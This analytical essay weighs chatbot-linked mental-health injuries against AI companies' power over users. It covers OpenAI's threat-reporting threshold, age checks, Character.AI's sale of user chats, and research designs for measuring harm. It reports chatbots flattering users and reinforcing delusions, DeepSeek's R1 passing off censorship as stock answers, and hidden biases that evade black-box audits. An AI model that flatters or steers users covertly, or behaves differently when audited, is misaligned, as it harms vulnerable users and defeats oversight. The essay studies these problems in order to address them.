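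The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shows what can happen when a company detects a possible threat but does not report it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to kill eight people there in February 2026. Its systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", in the words of a lawsuit quoted by Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI did not tell the police because, it later said, the chats had not shown a credible and imminent plan to hurt others, its threshold for reporting. After the attack it lowered the threshold so that staff could report someone who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

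Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026 for negligence and providing a defective product. More lawsuits in September added the allegation that public relations officials, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the authorities. OpenAI disputes this account of its decision, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

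The case for reporting is unusually strong in this case. OpenAI had already read the messages and judged them serious enough to ban the user, so telling the police would have reduced the user's privacy only a little further. A ban alone protects the company's product more than the public, because the person can open another account or use another chatbot. A therapist who heard the same things might well have had to act. But Canadian police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. Nobody can know whether another warning would have changed what the police did.

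The privacy case concerns everyone else whose messages a company would have to read and report. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is planning serious violence. A detector finds nine in ten of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others:

planners flagged = 800 × 0.9 = 720

others flagged ≈ 800,000,000 / 10,000 = 80,000

Fewer than 1% of the flagged people would be planning an attack. Human reviewers could clear most of the rest, but only by reading the private conversations of tens of thousands of people who were writing fiction, venting anger or describing a frightening thought. Each remaining mistake could send armed police to someone's door. A visit like that would be dangerous for a person with paranoid delusions and would seem to confirm them.

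People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect to be reported. Those who find it helpful to talk about their despair would lose that outlet, and the system would miss some of the warning signs it is supposed to detect. This risk is probably greater for suicidal thoughts, which are common and often pass, than for plans to kill other people. That is a good reason to set different reporting thresholds for the two, and to prefer alerting a contact whom a suicidal user has chosen over alerting the police.

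OpenAI chose both the reporting threshold that applied in June 2025 and the looser one that replaced it, without needing the agreement of a legislature, a court or its users. Someone worried about companies' power over users could accept that threats of violence should sometimes be reported and still object to the company setting the threshold alone. A law could instead set the threshold, require a person to review each case before the company reports it, and make the company publish how many reports it files and how many turn out to be mistaken. The company would still read the messages, but it would have less freedom to decide what to do with them.

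### Checking ages means collecting identity data

Rules for minors work only if a company knows which users are minors. Asking users for their birth date collects little information about them, but a child can easily lie. Estimating age from behaviour is harder to evade, but the company has to analyse how each person uses the chatbot. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can regain full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. People may reasonably hesitate to send these, since in 2025 hackers obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord from one of its contractors.

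Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states suing OpenAI accuse it, in a single claim, of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Both complaints can be justified, because a company might collect data to improve its products while neglecting to check ages. But gathering more information to check ages could make the consent problem worse.

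Some age checks reveal less personal information than others. A parent could enter a child's age once when setting up a phone, and the phone could send each app only the owner's age group (child, teenager or adult). The chatbot company does not see a passport. California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, takes roughly this approach. However, the approach gives Apple and Google, which make the software on most phones, a new role in deciding what children can use, and Google also makes a chatbot.

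### Who gets the chats when a company fails?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, along with users' conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the company had stored every exchange on its servers. People had often talked to its characters for weeks or months. In November, 42 state attorneys general objected to the terms of the auction. They want the bankruptcy court to address the risks to privacy and to minors before the company can sell its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

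The attorneys general said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile. Some chats were sexual, and others contained thoughts that users had shared with characters posing as therapists and doctors, according to the summary of California's press release in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company had disclosed was a business set up a day before Character.AI selected it.

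The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. A company that scores its users to protect them creates a list of vulnerable people, and that list can remain after the company is gone and its promises no longer apply. A new owner could use it to direct help to those users or to find the people who are easiest to influence.

In a December 2026 announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, though the sale still needed the court's approval. It also said that user data will move to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. On those terms, the sale would address the attorneys general's objection about children's chats, but only for users whom the company knows to be under 18. A child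 who registered with a false birth date would count as an adult, and their chats would go to the buyer. Better age checks would have prevented that, but they would also have added identity data to the company's records.

The sale weakens the argument that users can rely on a company's good intentions, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes approve a transfer that the company had promised not to make. The sale is not evidence that anyone has misused the chats. Such a sale cannot include chats the company has already deleted.

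### Remedies that need less data

The remedies differ in how much a company must learn about its users, and in who gains control.

| Remedy | What the company must know about users | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning chats and alerting others | What they write in private, and whom to contact | The company, unless a law sets the threshold |
| Age checks by the chatbot company | How they behave, or what they look like | The company and its contractors |
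| Less sycophantic models | Nothing new | Nobody new, since the company already chooses how the chatbot replies |
| Outside audits with test conversations | Nothing new | Auditors and whoever appoints them |
| Incident reports with totals only | Nothing beyond cases it already knows of | Regulators and the public |
| Deletion rights | Less than before | Users |

Making chatbots less sycophantic is probably the most attractive of these remedies. It protects adults as well as children, and it doesn't require the company to identify who is ill. In December 2025 a group of attorneys general wrote to AI companies, asking them to test models for sycophantic and delusional output before release and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". OpenAI answered that it shared their concerns and was reviewing the letter, according to California Insider. But the company still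 decides when a chatbot should disagree with someone. It is good for a model to contradict a user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him, but the same training could be used to discourage a political opinion.

Outside audits would help detect that kind of abuse. Auditors can learn a lot by sending a model conversations that are invented or donated by volunteers, as DelusionEval did. They would need access to real chats to find out how often dangerous replies occur, which brings back some of the privacy problem. Companies could reduce it by giving auditors summaries or samples without names, although a long personal conversation is often recognisable even without the name.

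Incident reporting could cover more than SB 243 does. A law could require companies to tell a regulator when they learn of a death or serious injury linked to their chatbots, as makers of medical devices in the United States already must. Regulators would then hear about cases that no family took to court. However, companies could report only the cases they knew about, and the requirement would give them a reason to search less thoroughly.

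Lawsuits can also restrain companies, but they may affect large and small ones differently. Goldman warns that if developers are liable for what others build with their models, they may stop sharing those models, which would make the industry even more concentrated. He is concerned about the claims against Google in the Garcia case, and his warning applies less to a lawsuit against a company over its own chatbot. A smaller company could still find it harder than OpenAI or Google to pay for lawyers, auditors and age checks.

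Deletion rights reduce a company's power most directly, but they can also erase evidence of harm to users. Much of what the public knows about Raine and Rottenberg comes from chats that their parents found after the two died. With automatic deletion, the parents might never have learned what the chatbot wrote. One compromise would let living users delete their chats at any time but require the company to preserve whatever remains once it learns of a death or serious injury. A court could then decide who may read those chats.

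## What evidence would show which danger is larger?

The argument over injuries and power mixes three questions: whether chatbots cause injury, whether companies have and use power over their users, and whether the same company decisions produce both problems. Answering one may not answer the others. For example, proof that ChatGPT had triggered a thousand cases of psychosis would not show that OpenAI could steer an election.

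| Question | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots cause injury? | People who get a more sycophantic version by chance have more psychiatric emergencies | Emergencies stay level after a company withdraws a risky model |
| Do companies have and use power over users? | Auditors find a consistent bias, and company records show who ordered it | Auditors with full access find no bias for years, and users who dislike a change leave easily |
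| Do the two share a cause? | Company tests show that changes which keep people talking also make replies more dangerous | The same model does as much harm when nobody profits from longer conversations |

Some results would count against one side in particular. A lasting rise in self-harm among teenagers who lost access to companion chatbots would weaken the case for putting injuries first. The case for putting power first would be weaker if private copies of a model, outside any company's control, hurt more users than the company's own version did. Sceptics would have to reconsider if heavy users had more first episodes of psychosis even after researchers accounted for their earlier health.

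### Linking health registers to chatbot use

Some countries and provinces keep health records that cover nearly all their residents. If researchers could link these to records of how much each person used a chatbot, they could compare rates of new illness in heavy and light users. Morrin and colleagues, in their paper on assessing whole conversations, propose a similar approach in which clinicians would report suspected cases, patients would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to later hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

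No published study appears to have linked a register to chatbot use. The Vanderbilt hospital study is a partial substitute. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report 28 cases of AI psychosis among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They had no chat logs and write that their design cannot establish causation.

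Research on cannabis shows what a register can do. Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, followed 13.6 million people in Ontario from 2006 to 2022, while Canada was relaxing its cannabis laws. They estimated the share of new schizophrenia cases that would not have occurred without severe cannabis use, if cannabis was a cause:

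share = proportion of new cases exposed × (hazard ratio − 1) / hazard ratio

The share of cases attributed to cannabis rose from 3.7% before legalisation to 10.3% after it. This share is the proportion of patients who were exposed, multiplied by (HR − 1) / HR, where the hazard ratio (HR) compares how quickly exposed and unexposed people develop the illness. If 30% of new psychosis patients had been heavy chatbot users, and heavy use raised the rate by 20%, the same formula would give 0.30 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 5% of cases.

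The main confounder is earlier illness. In Ontario, 43% of people with severe cannabis problems had needed emergency or hospital care for their mental health in the previous three years, compared with 3.5% of everyone else. Heavy chatbot users may also be more likely than light users to have a history of mental illness, and early psychosis may lead to heavier use. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only chatbot use from well before the first symptoms, but those symptoms are often hard to date.

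National trends alone would be a poor guide. In Ontario, the rate of new diagnoses of unspecified psychosis, the most common diagnosis among the Vanderbilt cases, rose by 84% between 2006 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. If the rate kept climbing after 2022, it would be easy to blame chatbots for a trend that was already under way. A flat rate wouldn't rule out harm from chatbots either, because the overall rate of schizophrenia in Ontario hardly changed between the policy periods while the share linked to cannabis nearly tripled.

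### How many people such a study would need

Suppose that researchers compare two groups of equal size, heavy users and everyone else, and want to detect a rate of new psychosis that is 20% higher among heavy users. A standard approximation gives the number of new cases they need:

cases = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 943

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the difference, if it is real, at 80%. The 4 applies because the groups are equal in size, and ln 1.2 is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates.

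Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and found 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years. A person-year is one person followed for one year. The study would therefore need:

943 / 0.000266 ≈ 3.5 million person-years

The uncertainty in the rate, from 22.0 to 31.7, gives a range of about 3.0 to 4.3 million person-years. The three-week trial of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,364 people, covered about 79.

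The amount of data needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If heavy use doubled the rate, about 65 cases and 250,000 person-years would be enough to detect it. A 5% rise would take some 13,000 cases and 50 million person-years. Unequal groups also increase the data needed. If only one person in 20 were a heavy user, detecting a 20% rise would take roughly 5,000 cases and 19 million person-years.

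Registers can supply numbers like these. *Temporal trends of psychiatric disorders incidence by sex, education and immigration status* covers about 5 million people in Sweden, followed for 56 to 58 million person-years between 2004 and 2019. After legalisation, Ontario recorded about 5,000 new cases of schizophrenia a year, enough to reach 943 in around ten weeks. Jongsma and colleagues found that population registers report higher rates of several psychotic disorders than studies of people's first contact with services, so using registers would shorten the wait.

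The companies' user populations are even larger. The 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 accumulated 3.5 million person-years in under two days. But OpenAI does not know which users later receive a diagnosis, and the registers do not record who uses ChatGPT. The Ontario researchers could identify severe cannabis use because hospitals have a diagnostic code for it, but there is no such code for heavy chatbot use.

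Linking the two kinds of record would create a very sensitive database, and a company that held it would have more power over its users. It would be safer for the company to send coded monthly totals of use to the register's secure research centre and receive no health data in return. Users would have to consent, and people who are becoming paranoid might be the least likely to agree.

### Staggered releases and sudden changes

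Companies can release a new version of a chatbot to some users before others. If they choose the early users at random, the release works like a randomised trial, and researchers could compare the health of the early and late groups. No company appears to have published such a comparison using medical outcomes.

The main confounder is that people who get a new model first may differ from those who get it later. Paying subscribers, for example, may get it early and probably use it more than other people. The time between the two groups getting the model can also be too short, since an illness that takes months to develop will not appear during a two-week release. Counting signs of distress in the chats would be a poor substitute for medical records, because a warmer chatbot might lead people to reveal more distress without making them more ill.

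The retirement of GPT-4o looks like an unusually good test because so many of the reported cases involve that model, but it happened gradually. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, restored it for paying users after a backlash, and withdrew it from its developer interface in February 2026. The users most attached to it could therefore keep it longest. The main confounder is that OpenAI was also adding other safeguards during those months, so any fall in emergencies might be partly due to the parental controls.

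GPT-4o's arrival raises similar problems. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) finds that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the model's release. Press coverage probably doesn't explain the rise, which began long before the subject attracted wide attention. But the posts, which show how people were using ChatGPT, don't establish whether it hurt them. Morrin and colleagues, who collected the 185 accounts of harm, note that OpenAI introduced memory across conversations in April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update. Even a proven rise in harm that summer would therefore not show which change caused it.

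Character.AI's limits on minors have a clearer date, because its ban on open-ended conversations took effect on 25 November 2025. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it:

effect = change among 17-year-olds − change among 18-year-olds

Suppose hospital visits for self-harm fell from 50 to 46 per 100,000 among 17-year-olds and from 40 to 39 among 18-year-olds. The estimated effect would be −4 − (−1), or three fewer visits per 100,000. Subtracting the change among 18-year-olds removes the effect of anything that influenced both ages equally, such as a new helpline.

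The main confounder is that many 17-year-olds may have kept using chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily young people can sign up with a false age, and some may have moved to another chatbot. Either would make the limits look less effective than they were. A register would also cover every 17-year-old, including those who had never used Character.AI. If one in ten had used it, and losing it cut their risk by a fifth, the rate for the whole age group would fall by only 2%.

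Chatbots might also benefit mental health. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a young user who, after losing access to a chatbot app, said it had helped them manage their mental health.

The largest study of such changes so far, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), lists 30 occasions when a company altered or ended people's relationships with a chatbot. For 19 of them, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, using automatic classifiers to label each one for signs of distress. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider shifts in mood.

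After a typical change in the study, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by about 11.5%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. When the company had removed or sharply restricted something that sustained the relationship, the odds were about 1.46 times what they would have been after a milder change. These results concern language in online communities, not clinical outcomes, and a classifier might mislabel a post mourning a companion's "death" as suicidal. The researchers also mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, so a typical product update probably causes less distress.

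Even if the distress is real, it does not show whether using the chatbot was good or bad for people. Smokers often feel worse in the weeks after they quit, although smoking was harming them. Do and colleagues found some signs that distress faded after its initial rise, but two weeks is too short to show whether people ended up better off. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies a similar method to a forum for people with AI partners around the release of GPT-5, but it tracks sentiment and topics, not health.

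### What would test companies' power

An audit for hidden steering would send a chatbot matched questions, such as the same request about two rival candidates or products, and look for a consistent difference in the answers. Auditors would have to repeat the questions over time, from many accounts and in several forms. The form matters because a model may censor its answers in one kind of task but not another. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions on subjects sensitive in China that DeepSeek's R1 model would not answer properly. In 97% of its replies, R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China instead of openly refusing. The researchers found no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate texts on such subjects, so an audit that tested only summaries would have missed it.

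Auditors also need to test the product that people use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that models averaged 3.4 percentage points higher on accuracy through developer interfaces than in the corresponding chatbots. The gaps can be much larger in conversations involving delusions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a simulated user held 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in ChatGPT and some through the developer interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 was somewhat worse in ChatGPT.

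The same study compared its October 2025 results with an earlier test in August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour through the developer interface. By October the ratio had reversed, although the version's name was the same. This is good evidence that a company can greatly change a model's behaviour without outsiders knowing why, so an audit that finds no problems can soon be out of date. As the title of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) indicates, outside tests can also miss a hidden bias that appears only under particular conditions.

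Internal experiments would reveal more about what a company wants. Companies can give different versions of a chatbot to different groups and compare how long people stay and how often they return. The most informative cases would be ones where one version kept people talking longer and another treated vulnerable users better. If a company knew the results and still regularly released the more engaging version, that would support both the charge that it abuses its power and the idea that injuries and power share a cause. If it regularly released the safer version even though people used it less, critics of its power would have to explain that choice.

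Records of who ordered a change to a chatbot, and the reason they gave, would distinguish deliberate steering from accidents. They could show, for example, whether xAI's account of unapproved changes to Grok's instructions is true. They would be less useful for detecting influence that nobody ordered, such as when a chatbot becomes manipulative because managers reward staff for longer conversations.

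One test of whether users can escape a company's power is how easily they can switch to a rival. Counting the people who leave after an unpopular change gives only partial evidence, because those who stay may be satisfied rather than trapped. An experiment could offer a random half of users a simple way to move their chat history and saved memories to a rival. If many more of them left than in the other half, the difficulty of moving had been holding people back.

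The list compiled by Do and colleagues suggests that companies often make it harder than necessary for users to leave or adjust. In 20 of the 30 cases, the company did not give adequate notice. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an old model. These figures are fairly direct evidence that companies have power over users, but weaker evidence that they abuse it, because half of the changes had a safety, legal or regulatory reason.

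### The same model at home and on a company's servers

Researchers could best separate the two concerns by randomly assigning volunteers to use either a private copy of an open-weight model on their own computers or a company's hosted version of the same model. They would then compare harm between the two groups.

| Private copy | Hosted version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Similar harm | The model's own behaviour |
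| Little harm | Harm | The company's design, such as its instructions, memory or reminders to return |
| Harm | Little harm | The company's safeguards protect users |
| Little harm | Little harm | The model is fairly safe, or the study missed a rare harm |

If the hosted version did harm and the private copy did not, researchers could add the company's features to the private copy one at a time. If harm appeared when they added the memory feature, for example, that would suggest memory was the cause.

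No published study appears to have made this comparison for mental health. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* comes closest, but OpenAI ran the model in both settings and no real users took part. Its contradictory results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest that a company's additions may help in some cases and hurt in others.

Naseh and colleagues compared political censorship in chatbots run privately and in versions hosted by the company. Alibaba's model QwQ clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 questions when they ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. The difference suggests that Alibaba had added something to the hosted version. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, censored its answers even when they ran it privately.

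R1 also shows the main weakness of the comparison. Its censorship appeared in the private copy because training had built it into the model, so finding the same behaviour in both versions does not rule out a deliberate choice by the company. The same would be true of sycophancy that came from training on users' approval. Researchers would still need the company's records to tell a deliberate choice from an accident of training.

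Users can alter a private copy of a model, but not a hosted version. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups altered R1 so that it would answer political questions. The paper also notes that with closed models, outsiders cannot tell which behaviour comes from the model and which from the filters around it. This seriously limits research on chatbot-linked harms, because the most used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run mainly on closed models.

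The comparison also couldn't ethically include people who were close to psychosis, and no trial of volunteers would reach three million person-years. Researchers would have to measure earlier signs, such as lost sleep or growing certainty in an odd belief. The experiments that Søren Dinesen Østergaard has called for would track volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity, according to Aarhus University. Researchers would also learn little about political power from these outcomes, because a hosted chatbot could sway its users' votes without causing any of them to lose sleep.

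### What no study can settle

Suppose that perfect studies found that a chatbot caused 100 deaths a year and slightly shifted the political opinions of 10 million people in a direction its owner chose. That is 100,000 people influenced for each death. Two people who accepted these findings could still disagree about whether the injuries or the owner's power is the larger danger, because one might think a death is worse than 100,000 such shifts and the other might think the opposite.

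More data on what the shifts led to could narrow the disagreement. If they had decided an election, and the winner had cut a health service, some of the influence's effects could be counted in deaths. But much of what people dislike about manipulation doesn't depend on such results.

Ruan and colleagues argue that societies should choose democratically how to weigh AI's different effects on people's lives. They also want limits on trading one effect against another, so that a small gain for many people cannot outweigh an unacceptable loss for a few. This rule would favour preventing deaths over preserving a convenience that millions enjoy. It is less helpful when the choice is between losses, and people would still have to decide which losses are unacceptable.

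A study also cannot show whether a company wrongs people by holding power over them that it never uses. Ten years of audits that found no harm would reassure someone who counts only harm, but not someone who accepts Philip Pettit's view that unchecked power over people dominates them even if it is never used. Researchers can find out whether users, courts or regulators can stop a company, but whether people are wronged by living without such checks is a moral question.
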